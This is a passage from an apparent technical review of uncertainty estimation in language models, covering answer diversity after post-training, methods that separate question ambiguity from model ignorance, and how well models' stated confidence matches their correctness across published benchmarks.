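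*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found that post-training can considerably narrow the spread of answers. The main test drew ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. All ten answers from the open model Qwen3-14B fell into one group on 1.0% of questions before post-training and 28.5% after. On such questions entropy is always zero, so the AUROC is 0.5 by definition.

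The effect varied widely between models. After post-training, the single-group rate was 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B. In one series of models, it rose from zero to 1.5% after training on example replies, then to 4.0% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Another series that also used preference training ended at 0.5%. The training recipe therefore seems to matter more than whether a model has had post-training.

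Raising the temperature didn't add much variety. In the main run, the answers to 40% of the 790 questions formed a single group at temperature 1, compared with 38% at temperature 1.5. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 raised the share to 62%.

The exact rates depend on the grouping method. Liu's main method compares the word pairs that two answers share, which may make a rambling model look more varied, and models often ramble before post-training. Grouping answers by similarity of meaning instead raised the single-group share in the main run from 40% to 79%.

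The single-group rates measure only spread, so it is harder to tell whether the narrowing came without any gain in accuracy. A model that has become better at recalling facts should also vary less. A fair test would grade answers to the same questions before and after post-training and count how many wrong answers had become uniform. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to conclude that some post-training removes useful variation, but not that all of the lost variation was useful. An operator who relies on repeated answers should recheck the method after every model update, even if the new version scores higher on accuracy.

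### What repetition costs

Five repeats generate about five times as much text as one reply, and a test of 1,000 questions with ten repeats needs 10,000 replies. Grouping the answers by meaning adds up to 90 judgements for every ten answers, because they form 45 pairs and each pair is checked in both directions, though a small model can make these judgements with little compute. For a reasoning model, generating the replies takes most of the compute, because each one includes a full course of reasoning.

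Stopping as soon as two answers disagree reduces the number of repeats, but questions whose answers all agree still need every repeat. In the tests by Arana and colleagues, stopping at the first disagreement could have avoided at most about 11% of the replies.

Another way is to make each repeat more informative. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, steer the model away from meanings it has already produced by lowering, at each step, the probability of words that would make the new answer resemble an earlier one. Steering alone would exaggerate the spread of answers, so they weight each answer by its probability without steering divided by its probability with steering. The same number of replies covers more meanings this way, but the method needs control over how the model picks each token, which many commercial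 services don't offer.

Repeated queries can also help identify which questions need more computation. Arana and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step only when their five answers disagreed. This raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3% and used 22.5% fewer tokens than doing so every time. The gain is what we would expect if the second attempt corrected all 61 errors among the varying answers and left the 40 repeated errors unchanged.

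Asking for step-by-step reasoning on every prompt reportedly gave 100% accuracy, which is hard to believe given that GPT-4o-mini had got 40% of the multiple-choice questions wrong. If it were true, one reply with step-by-step reasoning would have been cheaper and more accurate than five without it.

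## Do varying answers mean that the question is ambiguous or that the model does not know?

Suppose someone asks a model the World Series question ten times and gets "the Yankees" five times and "Yogi Berra" five times. They also ask ten times when a certain small-town bridge opened, and get "1912" five times and "1932" five times. Semantic entropy is 1 bit for both questions, because it depends only on how many answers fall into each group. But the model should respond to the first question by asking for clarification or giving both answers, and to the second by saying "I don't know".

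### Splitting the entropy in two

Information theory has a formula that separates the two cases:

total entropy = information that the reading carries about the answer + average entropy left once the reading is fixed

In symbols, with A for the answer and R for the reading,

H(A) = I(A; R) + Σ P(r) × H(A | R = r).

The information term is the average drop in the entropy of the answers when someone specifies what the question means. In the World Series example, specifying the meaning removes all the variation. In the bridge example, it changes nothing because the question has only one meaning. The third row of the table shows a mixed case. The model interprets the World Series question as asking for a team half the time and a player half the time. It always names the Yankees as the team, but names Berra and Joe DiMaggio equally often as the player.

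| Case | Total | From the reading | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Series, both answers known | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| Bridge date | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| World Series, unsure of the player | 1.5 bits | 1 | 0.5 |

The information term only measures ambiguity that changes the model's answers. If two readings of a question have the same answer, the term is zero, which is sensible because asking which one was meant would gain nothing. But it is also zero if the model makes the same guesses whichever reading it gets, so a model's ignorance can hide an ambiguity that would show up in a better model's answers.

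The formula is exact, but nobody can observe which interpretation of the question a model used when it answered. The methods below differ mainly in how they deal with this.

### Clarifying the question and asking again

In 2023, *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* tested whether samples from Google's PaLM model could predict which AmbigQA questions human annotators had labelled ambiguous. The best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous. One explanation the paper considers is that all search queries are somewhat ambiguous, which would make any yes-or-no label partly arbitrary.

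Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, got better results by adding clarifications to the question. One model writes a set of clarifications, such as "the question is about players". Another model then answers the original question with each clarification attached, ten times per version in their experiments. The average entropy of the answers within each version estimates the uncertainty that remains once the question's interpretation is fixed. The entropy of all the answers pooled, minus that average, estimates the uncertainty due to ambiguity.

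The method needs no access to a model's internals, but it does need good clarifications. To write them, Hou and colleagues tried GPT-4 and a small Llama model that they had trained for the task in under ten minutes on four high-end processors. They tested the method on 200 AmbigQA questions and on AmbigInst, a set of deliberately vague instructions that they generated with ChatGPT. The table shows how well each score separated ambiguous from unambiguous items, measured by AUROC.

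| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Clarifications from the small Llama model | 0.67 | not tested |
| Clarifications from a GPT model | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Readings supplied with the dataset | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Semantic entropy did little better than chance on AmbigQA, as one would expect of a measure that can't distinguish an ambiguous question from one the model doesn't know the answer to. When Hou and colleagues clarified questions that they had already clarified once, the ambiguity estimate dropped sharply, which suggests that the first clarification had removed much of the ambiguity.

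### Why a model's list of readings may be incomplete

The gap between 0.72 and 0.90 suggests that the GPT model's clarifications missed many of the readings that people had found. Part of the gap may instead arise because AmbigQA lists several readings only for questions that its annotators labelled ambiguous, so the lists themselves hint at the label. But there is good reason to expect omissions, since the AmbigQA paper reports that many of the dataset's ambiguities become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages.

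Listing a question's possible readings also takes knowledge. One AmbigQA question asks where "the new fallout game" takes place, and one of its readings is Fallout 76, which is set in Appalachia. A model that finished training before that game came out can't list this reading or give the answer that goes with it, so the two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than the formula implies.

A poor list of clarifications can make ambiguity look like ignorance or hide it entirely. Suppose the clarifications for the World Series question are "counting all seasons" and "counting only seasons since 1903", the year of the first World Series. Neither settles whether the user means teams or players, so the answers to each version still split 5 to 5 between the Yankees and Berra, and the calculation gives 0 bits of ambiguity and 1 bit of ignorance. If the list has only the team reading, every answer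 is "the Yankees" and the calculation gives zero for both. Asking the model the original question as well can expose this second error. If Berra appears among those answers but under none of the clarifications, the list is probably missing a reading.

Lists can also be too long. A model that must produce clarifications may invent distinctions for a clear question. In tests by Hou and colleagues, the unambiguous AmbigQA questions had an average ambiguity of 0.28, compared with 0.67 for the ambiguous ones. The formula also requires the probability of each reading, because if nine of ten readings are far-fetched, weighting all ten equally gives a misleading average.

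### Measuring how far apart the answers are

Semantic entropy puts two answers either in the same group or in different ones. Walha and colleagues keep the clarifications but replace the groups with degrees of similarity. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a formula gives each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of the square table of these similarities, once divided by the number of answers, add up to 1 and can go into the usual entropy formula as if they were probabilities. The result is called von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics.

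For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical answers have an entropy of 0 and unrelated ones have 1 bit, as before. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have about 0.47 bits, whereas grouping would give either 0 or 1. This works well for answers such as "very hot" and "fairly hot", but less well for the bridge example, because the model that measures similarity may rate "1912" and "1932" as similar even though at least one of them is wrong.

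The method allows up to ten clarifications with ten answers each, so a single question can take 100 replies. Walha and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the clarifications and tested two answering models, Phi-4 and Llama 4 Maverick. On AmbigInst, their method reached an AUROC of about 0.86 with both models, compared with 0.72 and 0.70 for Hou and colleagues' method. The improvement was smaller on AmbigQA, and almost zero with Llama.

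Even with 100 replies, ignorance can be mistaken for ambiguity. Suppose a model has no idea when the bridge opened and guesses evenly among ten years, and the ten clarifications are harmless rewordings of the question. The ten answers to each rewording will miss some of the years by chance, so they will look less varied than they should. If one counts answers in groups, about 0.7 bits of ignorance will on average show up as ambiguity.

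*Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of splitting a total by testing for ambiguity and ignorance separately. To test for ambiguity, it has a model write 20 expanded versions of the question without answering them. A vague question should lead to versions that differ widely. The method then represents each version as an arrow and computes the volume of the box that the arrows span. With two arrows of length 1 and similarity s, the box is a parallelogram of area √(1 − s²), which is 0 for identical versions and 1 for unrelated ones. To test for ignorance, the method does the same with 20 answers.

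The answer test worked fairly well. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it detected wrong answers from a very small Llama model with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for semantic entropy. The ambiguity test was right on only 58.0% of questions in one balanced benchmark and 55.7% in AmbigQA. Its F1 scores were 69% and 68%, close to the 67% that a program would get on balanced data by calling every question ambiguous.

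The two tests together don't separate ambiguity from a model's lack of knowledge either. Ten answers split between the Yankees and Berra would still count as a sign of hallucination, even if the question is ambiguous. Li and colleagues accept that the answer test reflects a model's limitations only after someone has ruled out ambiguity, so a system would have to run the ambiguity test first and rely on its result, although it is the weaker of the two. They also exclude confident errors.

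### Finding the words that cause the ambiguity

A single ambiguity score for a whole question doesn't show the user which part to clarify. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) presents ShaQ, a method that divides the ambiguity among the question's phrases. In the paper's example, a man in a suit walks into a bank, and the question is whether he went there to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or the side of a river.

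ShaQ uses one model to find the ambiguous phrases, another to write clarifications for each phrase, a third to answer the question under every combination of clarifications, and a fourth to group the answers. It then calculates how much clarifying each set of phrases reduces the entropy. Suppose that clarifying "the man" alone removes 0.5 bits, clarifying "the bank" alone removes 0.1, and clarifying both removes 1. Clarifying "the man" then removes 0.5 bits if it comes first and 0.9 if it comes second. Its Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average over the possible orders, which is 0.7. The value for "the bank" is the average of 0.1 and 0.5, which is 0.3, so the two values add up to the 1 bit removed by clarifying both.

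The number of combinations grows quickly. Three phrases with three clarifications each give 27 versions of the question, and each version needs several answers. ShaQ also generates the clarifications for each phrase independently, so it includes combinations that make little sense, such as a bank robber by a river.

On AmbiEnt, which tests whether one sentence follows from another when the wording is ambiguous, ShaQ detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for Hou and colleagues' method. Ambiguity was again harder to detect on AmbigQA. The next table lists the AmbigQA results from the three clarification-based studies.

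| Tested by | Answering model | Semantic entropy | Method of Hou and colleagues | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 0.55 | 0.72 | |
| Walha and colleagues | Phi-4 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Walha and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini | | 0.65 | 0.64 |

No later study has matched the result that Hou and colleagues first reported for their method. The later studies used other models and probably other instructions for writing the clarifications, so they aren't strict replications. Hou and Walha each used only 200 questions, which gives an AUROC near 0.65 a margin of error of about ±0.08, so most of the differences between methods in this table could be chance. It seems safe to say that clarifying and re-asking detects ambiguity better than the spread of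 answers alone, but still gets about a third of the comparisons wrong on real search queries.

Lee and colleagues also had a model play a user who rewrites an ambiguous question after seeing the uncertainty scores. When it saw a score for each phrase, it changed 5.5 words on average, and the entropy of the answers fell from about 0.38 to 0.34. When it saw a single score from the method of Hou and colleagues, it changed 6.8 words and the entropy rose to 0.44. Knowing which words to change seems to help, though a drop of 0.04 is very small. In a simulated medical interview, ShaQ picked out the words "pretty dark" in a description of phlegm, and the doctor then asked whether it contained blood. A person would want this kind of clarification, but this is one selected example.

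### Several right answers to a clear question

All of these methods assume that a question with one reading has one right answer. The question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" is clear, but heat, fuel and oxygen are all right answers. If a model gives each of them a third of the time, the formula attributes 0 bits to ambiguity and 1.58 bits to ignorance, even though the model knows all three answers.

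In 2024 Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a method for this case, often called iterative prompting. It puts a possible answer into the prompt and asks the question again. If the model has learned all the right answers, its second answer should not depend on the suggested one, but if it is guessing, it may copy the suggestion. The method measures ignorance as the information that one answer carries about the next. This is 0 bits if the answers are independent and 1 bit if a model whose answers split 5 to 5 always repeats the suggested one. The method fits the World Series question less well, because a prompt that mentions Yogi Berra also indicates that the question is about players.

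Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested this method and six others on questions with several right answers. They assumed that an ideal model would give each answer in proportion to how often its training text states it, and used English Wikipedia as a stand-in for that text. For each question, they searched for passages that contained a keyword from the question and one of the answers, then had a second model check that each passage stated the fact. They counted 31 statements that heat is part of the fire triangle, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so the ideal shares are 35%, 36% and 29% (after rounding). Counts from two other large collections of text gave similar shares.

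This produced 468 questions from an existing dataset called MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, all reworded to ask for a single answer. Tomov and colleagues define a model's ignorance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal shares p* and the model's own shares p,

KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p* × log(p*/p),

which is zero when the two match and grows as they move apart. They then checked how often each method ranked two questions in the right order of ignorance, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each before and after training to follow instructions.

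| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR (weights answers and words by relevance) | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe of the internal state | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
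| Small neural network on the internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every method got much worse when questions had several right answers. Tomov and colleagues call the results close to random, which is fair for MAQA but a little harsh for AmbigQA, where many questions have one answer that is far more common than the rest. Iterative prompting was designed for this situation but did no better than semantic entropy. Tomov and colleagues think its assumption is wrong, since other research has found that models often follow a statement in the prompt even when it conflicts with what they have learned.

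The problem was worse with larger models. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, semantic entropy's score improved from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Small models often don't know any of the answers and their guesses vary widely, so wide variation still indicates ignorance. A large model's answers are more likely to vary because it knows several right ones.

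Tomov and colleagues also prove that the failure of semantic entropy was unavoidable. If a question has one right answer, p* gives it all the probability, and the divergence reduces to −log p(right answer). A model with a 5 to 5 split gives no answer more than 50%, so its ignorance is at least 1 bit, and high entropy reliably means high ignorance. If a question can have several right answers, p* can be any distribution. For any p, ignorance is zero if p* is the same as p, but if the only right answer is the one with the smallest share in p, ignorance is −log of that share, which is at least log K for K possible answers. Because p is the same in both cases, no calculation that uses only p can tell them apart.

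The same reasoning applies to disagreement among models. If three models each always name a different component of the fire triangle, they disagree as much as possible, yet the average of their answer distributions is almost exactly right.

### Do these studies measure the same thing?

The successes and failures above are compatible because the studies test different things. Hou, Walha and Lee mostly test whether a score matches annotators' labels of ambiguity. When Hou and Walha test whether a score predicts wrong answers, they use the total entropy, on questions that mostly have one accepted answer. Walha and colleagues reach an AUROC of 0.92 for Phi-4 on TriviaQA with this total. None of them checks whether the leftover term by itself predicts errors on ambiguous questions, which an operator would need to know to choose between asking for clarification and abstaining. Hou and colleagues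 acknowledge that this term departs from the usual definition of ignorance, and they concentrate on the other term.

Tomov and colleagues measure something stricter and a little odd. They expect a model's answers to match proportions counted from Wikipedia, so a model asked to name one princess in *Frozen* should say Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33%. A model that always says Elsa is always right, but its measured ignorance is about 1.3 bits, more than the 1 bit for the model that splits its answers between two dates for the bridge. Few users would rank the two models that way. Models trained to follow instructions gave only one answer to most questions, so this problem must affect a good part of the results. Nobody has shown that even a perfect model would reproduce Wikipedia's proportions. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge this last point and found that adding noise to the proportions made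 the methods look even worse.

The theoretical result doesn't depend on these proportions. Ten answers split evenly between Elsa and Anna are all correct, while ten split evenly between 1912 and 1932 include at least five wrong ones, even though the counts are the same. The proof covers only methods that use the answers to one fixed prompt, so clarifying the question and asking again might still help, though Tomov and colleagues didn't test this. For the fire triangle, an operator could ask for all three components at once, so that the only correct answer is the full list.

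*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* comes closest to the test that the later studies leave out. It had PaLM state an interpretation before each answer, sampled ten answers, and counted how many matched the answer at temperature 0. This count was the most reliable guide to when the model should abstain, and its advantage over the model's own probabilities was larger on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. So the same kind of count that could barely detect ambiguity still helped to decide whether to trust an answer. PaLM is long out of date, and the experiment is worth repeating with current models, whose answers often vary much less.

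## How well do a model's own confidence statements match its correctness?

Most models state high confidence in nearly everything they answer, including much of what they get wrong. Their stated confidence still gives some indication of which answers are right, with AUROCs of about 0.7 for the reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested. But when models state 90% confidence, their accuracy is often well below 90%, and the gap tends to be widest on hard questions, where a warning would be most useful.

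### Ways to ask a model how sure it is

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage along with the answer. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried four versions of this request in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. The first just asked for an answer and a confidence. The second told the model to reason step by step before giving both, and the third asked for a confidence at every step. The fourth asked for the five most likely answers with a confidence for each, so the model had to consider alternatives.

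Models also express confidence in words, as in "It's probably Yogi Berra". Words suit a conversation better than percentages, but someone has to turn them into numbers before checking them, and readers disagree about how likely "probably" is. Mei and colleagues asked only for numbers because people from different cultures interpret expressions of confidence differently.

A third way is to measure confidence from the model's token probabilities, which requires access to them but doesn't require the model to state a confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question with one of its own answers and asked whether the answer was true or false. They then recorded the probability that the model gave to "True", which they call P(True).

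They also added a small extra output to the model and trained it to estimate, before the model answers, P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The right value is the share of the model's answers at temperature 1 that are correct. If a model names Berra in seven of ten tries and Berra is correct, P(IK) for that question should be about 0.7.

### How to check the reports

The usual check of calibration sorts a large number of graded answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

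ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (r − y)², where r is the stated probability that an answer is right and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that always states 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and six are right. Each right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. If the model had stated 60% each time, the score would be (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10 = 0.24. The table adds two more sets of stated confidences for the same ten answers.

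| Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all ten | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 99% on the right ones, 98% on the wrong ones | 0.38 | 0.39 | 1 |

The reports in the third row are perfectly calibrated, as is reporting 60% for every answer, but they have a better Brier score because they give a user some idea of which answers to check. The last row has the worst Brier score despite its perfect AUROC, because the model is nearly certain even of its wrong answers.

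The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best average score by stating the true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states r, the average score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when r = p.

Some plausible scores lack this property. If an examiner used the absolute difference between r and y instead of its square, a model could lower its average penalty by exaggerating its confidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% would give an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while stating 100% would give only 0.4.

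The logarithmic score, or log loss, is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. With natural logarithms, a wrong answer stated at 99% confidence scores 4.6, and for one stated at 100% the score is infinite.

ECE isn't a proper scoring rule, as the second row of the table shows, and it also depends on where the bins begin and end. Chance also adds to it. If a model's answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time in the long run, the accuracy in a bin of ten answers will still differ from 80% by about 10 percentage points on average, and in a bin of 100 by about 3 points. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) confirmed a similar effect for calibration within subgroups in *ProbabilityBench*. They scored the exact true probabilities as if a model had stated them and got an error above zero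 at every sample size they tried.

Where a public benchmark reports calibration error, as Humanity's Last Exam does, a reader should look at it together with accuracy.

### Early results from Anthropic's models

Kadavath and colleagues tested four models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. When they gave an option a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Later models had similar trouble in the removed-option test.

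The models were worse at judging their own answers, which they tended to rate as plausible. Worked examples improved the calibration of P(True). So did showing a model several of its other answers before it judged one, presumably because it could then take other possible answers into account.

After training on trivia, a model's P(IK) partly predicted which arithmetic and programming questions it would answer correctly, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated on those subjects. P(IK) rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant source or a useful hint.

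Nearly all of these tests used models straight from pretraining. Kadavath and colleagues looked only briefly at versions with further training on human preferences, which seemed miscalibrated until the team adjusted the temperature. Today's models have had much more post-training, so we would need new evidence to show that the 2022 paper's encouraging title holds for them.

### Reasoning models

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They used five question sets, ranging from school science to the obscure facts in SimpleQA. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They were well calibrated on two older sets where they rarely made mistakes, and much less so on the other three.

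Across the five sets, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, the best calibrated of the four models. Each figure rests on only five points, but a model that states about the same confidence on every question would be expected to produce this pattern. If it always states 90%, its ECE is 30 points when it gets 60% right and 5 points when it gets 85% right. A low ECE on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that the model would state lower confidence on questions beyond its ability.

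Longer reasoning, which Mei and colleagues could test only on Claude and o3-mini, had mixed effects. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, where more thought can help, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. SimpleQA asks for facts, such as dates, which reasoning can't supply if the model never learned them. There, higher effort raised accuracy slightly and ECE by much more, as the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

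Mei and colleagues also tried having a model review the reasoning in a fresh session. In one example, the question was when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. The model guessed 1961 from the two men's early careers and gave 75% confidence, but the right answer is 1969. When instructed to look for flaws, the reviewer noted that the date was a guess and lowered the confidence to 20%.

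This kind of review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made it worse for Claude. Asking for flaws worked better than asking neutrally for a second opinion. Part of the improvement may come from generally lower confidence, which would help on SimpleQA because the models get many of its questions wrong. On StrategyQA, an easier set, the most critical version of the review slightly increased ECE. Calibration error alone can't show whether the reviewer got better at spotting which answers were wrong.

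### Long answers

Two benchmarks from 2026 test confidence in longer replies, and both find that stated confidence is a weak guide to correctness. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses from open-weight models to science and mathematics questions. Average reply length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA. For multiple-choice questions, they had the models reason about each option separately and decide whether it was correct.

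They then applied several confidence measures to the same replies. The models' stated percentages clustered on a few high values. In models trained to follow instructions but not to reason, these percentages showed no relation to accuracy. Some reasoning models, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss, did a little better on the hardest sets. P(True) also failed, since many models gave "True" a probability near 1 regardless of the answer.

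Müller and colleagues distinguish this collapse from ordinary overconfidence. If answers given with 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, and those given with 80% confidence are right 50% of the time, an operator can correct the numbers with a conversion table. But if every answer is given with 95% confidence, no conversion table can separate the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones.

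Only agreement among ten replies was well calibrated, meaning that when eight of ten replies agreed, their answer was right about 80% of the time. But in the tests by Arana and colleagues, almost one in ten unanimous answers was wrong, so reading full agreement as 100% would have been overconfident. Müller and colleagues themselves warn that repeated errors, ambiguous questions and mistakes in grouping the answers can make the measure unreliable.

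Their main summary of calibration correlates confidence with accuracy across bins and weights every bin equally, so a few answers at 40% confidence count as much as thousands at 95%. This makes the correlations noisy for models that rarely state low confidence, although the plots of the stated values show the collapse directly.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its benchmark, SALT, uses computer-generated tasks that have exactly one correct long answer, such as multiplying two matrices or predicting a program's output, so software can mark every number in the answer without a human or a language model as judge.

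Amit and colleagues found that scores based on token probabilities beat stated confidence on both calibration and ranking. They used the probabilities of the answer's own tokens and rescaled the scores before measuring calibration. Müller and colleagues used a different measure, P(True), which comes from a separate question about the finished answer, so their seemingly opposite finding does not necessarily conflict with this one. In both studies, the percentage a model wrote down as its confidence was a poor guide to errors in long answers.

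Even the better scores were poor at picking out small errors within a single answer, where many models' scores ranked right items above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.7. They ranked whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, more accurately. A user could therefore use them to tell which part of a long answer to recheck, but often not which number in it is wrong.

Amit and colleagues also compared models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the share of correct items by 78.2% and lowered calibration error by 60.8%, both in relative terms, but AUROC fell by 23.3%. They attribute the better calibration entirely to higher accuracy, which fits the example of a model that always states 90%. AUROC may have fallen because a model that has already worked out a number in its reasoning only has to copy it into the answer, and it will copy a wrong number with nearly the same probability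 as a right one.

### A test with known probabilities

With real questions, nobody knows the true probability that an answer is right, so examiners have to average over many answers. Dai and colleagues avoid this by inventing small worlds in which they can calculate the probability of each outcome exactly. The model reads a memo containing some of the relevant facts, then states the probability of an event, such as a company defaulting or a journal accepting a paper.

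One of these worlds is simple enough to work out by hand. An AI program files reports, each labelled with 16 random letters. Half the time it leaks a secret letter by writing it at a fixed position in the label. In one memo, the secret letter lies somewhere between a and h, and the letter at the relevant position is h. If the program leaked the secret, the chance of an h there is 1 in 8, and if it didn't, the chance is 1 in 26. The probability of a leak is therefore

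(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26) = 26/34 ≈ 76.5%.

The memo doesn't specify which position matters. The model has to learn that from examples, which pair other memos with what happened but don't include the probabilities.

Dai and colleagues tested 16 models on 25 examples each. They measured how far the models' reports were from the truth with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Tomov and colleagues also used to measure ignorance. Here it equals the avoidable part of a model's log loss. Eight of the models write text, and the other eight are "decision models", built to return a probability instead. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the truth on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest on the other two worlds. Decision models were usually the best value for money, and more expensive models didn't reliably give better probabilities.

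More examples sometimes made the reports less accurate. On peer review, the divergence for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50, while the divergence for Jev, a decision model, fell from 0.248 to 0.203. The published details of that world imply that always stating the overall acceptance rate, 24.1%, would give a divergence of about 0.36. With 50 examples, Luna's reports were therefore less accurate on average than that constant figure, although they had been much more accurate with no examples.

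This test measures a narrower skill than confidence in one's own answers. The model has to turn the evidence it is given into a probability, rather than judge whether it has learned a fact, and it could be good at one and poor at the other. But a wrong probability in this test can't be explained by a bad answer key or an unlucky sample of outcomes, so the result is unusually clear evidence that current models can misstate probabilities.

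### Matching the answers instead of the facts

A confidence report can also be accurate in the sense that it matches how much the model's own answers vary. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) call this faithfulness in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They compare how decisively a reply states something with the model's intrinsic confidence, which repeated answers can reveal. If a model answers "Yogi Berra" seven times in ten, "I'm fairly sure it's Berra" is faithful. The measure penalises both a flat "Yogi Berra", which is too decisive, and "I really have no idea, perhaps Berra", which is too timid.

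Yona and colleagues found that the models of 2024 were poor at matching their hedges to how much their answers varied. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) described the same problem, even in strong models, in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. The models gave different answers to repeated queries, but each reply usually had no hedge or one that didn't reflect the variation.

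A model that always makes the same mistake can be faithful without being correct. For example, it might answer "1912" all ten times it is asked when a bridge opened, although the bridge opened in 1932.

| Stated confidence in "1912" | Gap from the model's own agreement (100%) | Brier score for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The 95% report would badly mislead a user, even though it is almost perfectly faithful. The 10% report would serve the user well, but it is unfaithful because nothing in the model's answers suggests doubt. Tests by Arana and colleagues showed that such repeated errors aren't rare, and a perfectly faithful model would state full confidence in each one.

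*MetaFaith* (2025) separately compares a model's wording with its intrinsic confidence, and its intrinsic confidence with its accuracy. The model's wording can mislead if either match is poor, but the two problems suggest different remedies. If a model's answers vary while its wording stays the same, it should hedge more. If it is consistently wrong about small-town bridges, it would need to learn from graded answers that its consistency on that subject is little evidence of correctness.

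For someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, correctness matters more than faithfulness. But an examiner can measure faithfulness without an answer key, and faithfulness rules out one kind of bluffing, in which a model gives a different answer each time and sounds sure of all of them.

### What does "90% confident" refer to?

A percentage can be impossible to check if nobody has specified what it is a percentage of. This matters most for ambiguous and out-of-scope requests, as some hypothetical replies show.

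| Reply with "90% confident" | What the 90% could refer to |
|---|---|
| "The Yankees", to the World Series question | That the Yankees lead among teams, or that the user meant teams and the answer is right |
| "27 titles", when the supplied page doesn't say | That the number is true, or that the page supports it |
| "I can only help with orders" | That the request is outside the shop's task |
| "I don't know" | That any answer from the model would be wrong, or that nobody knows |

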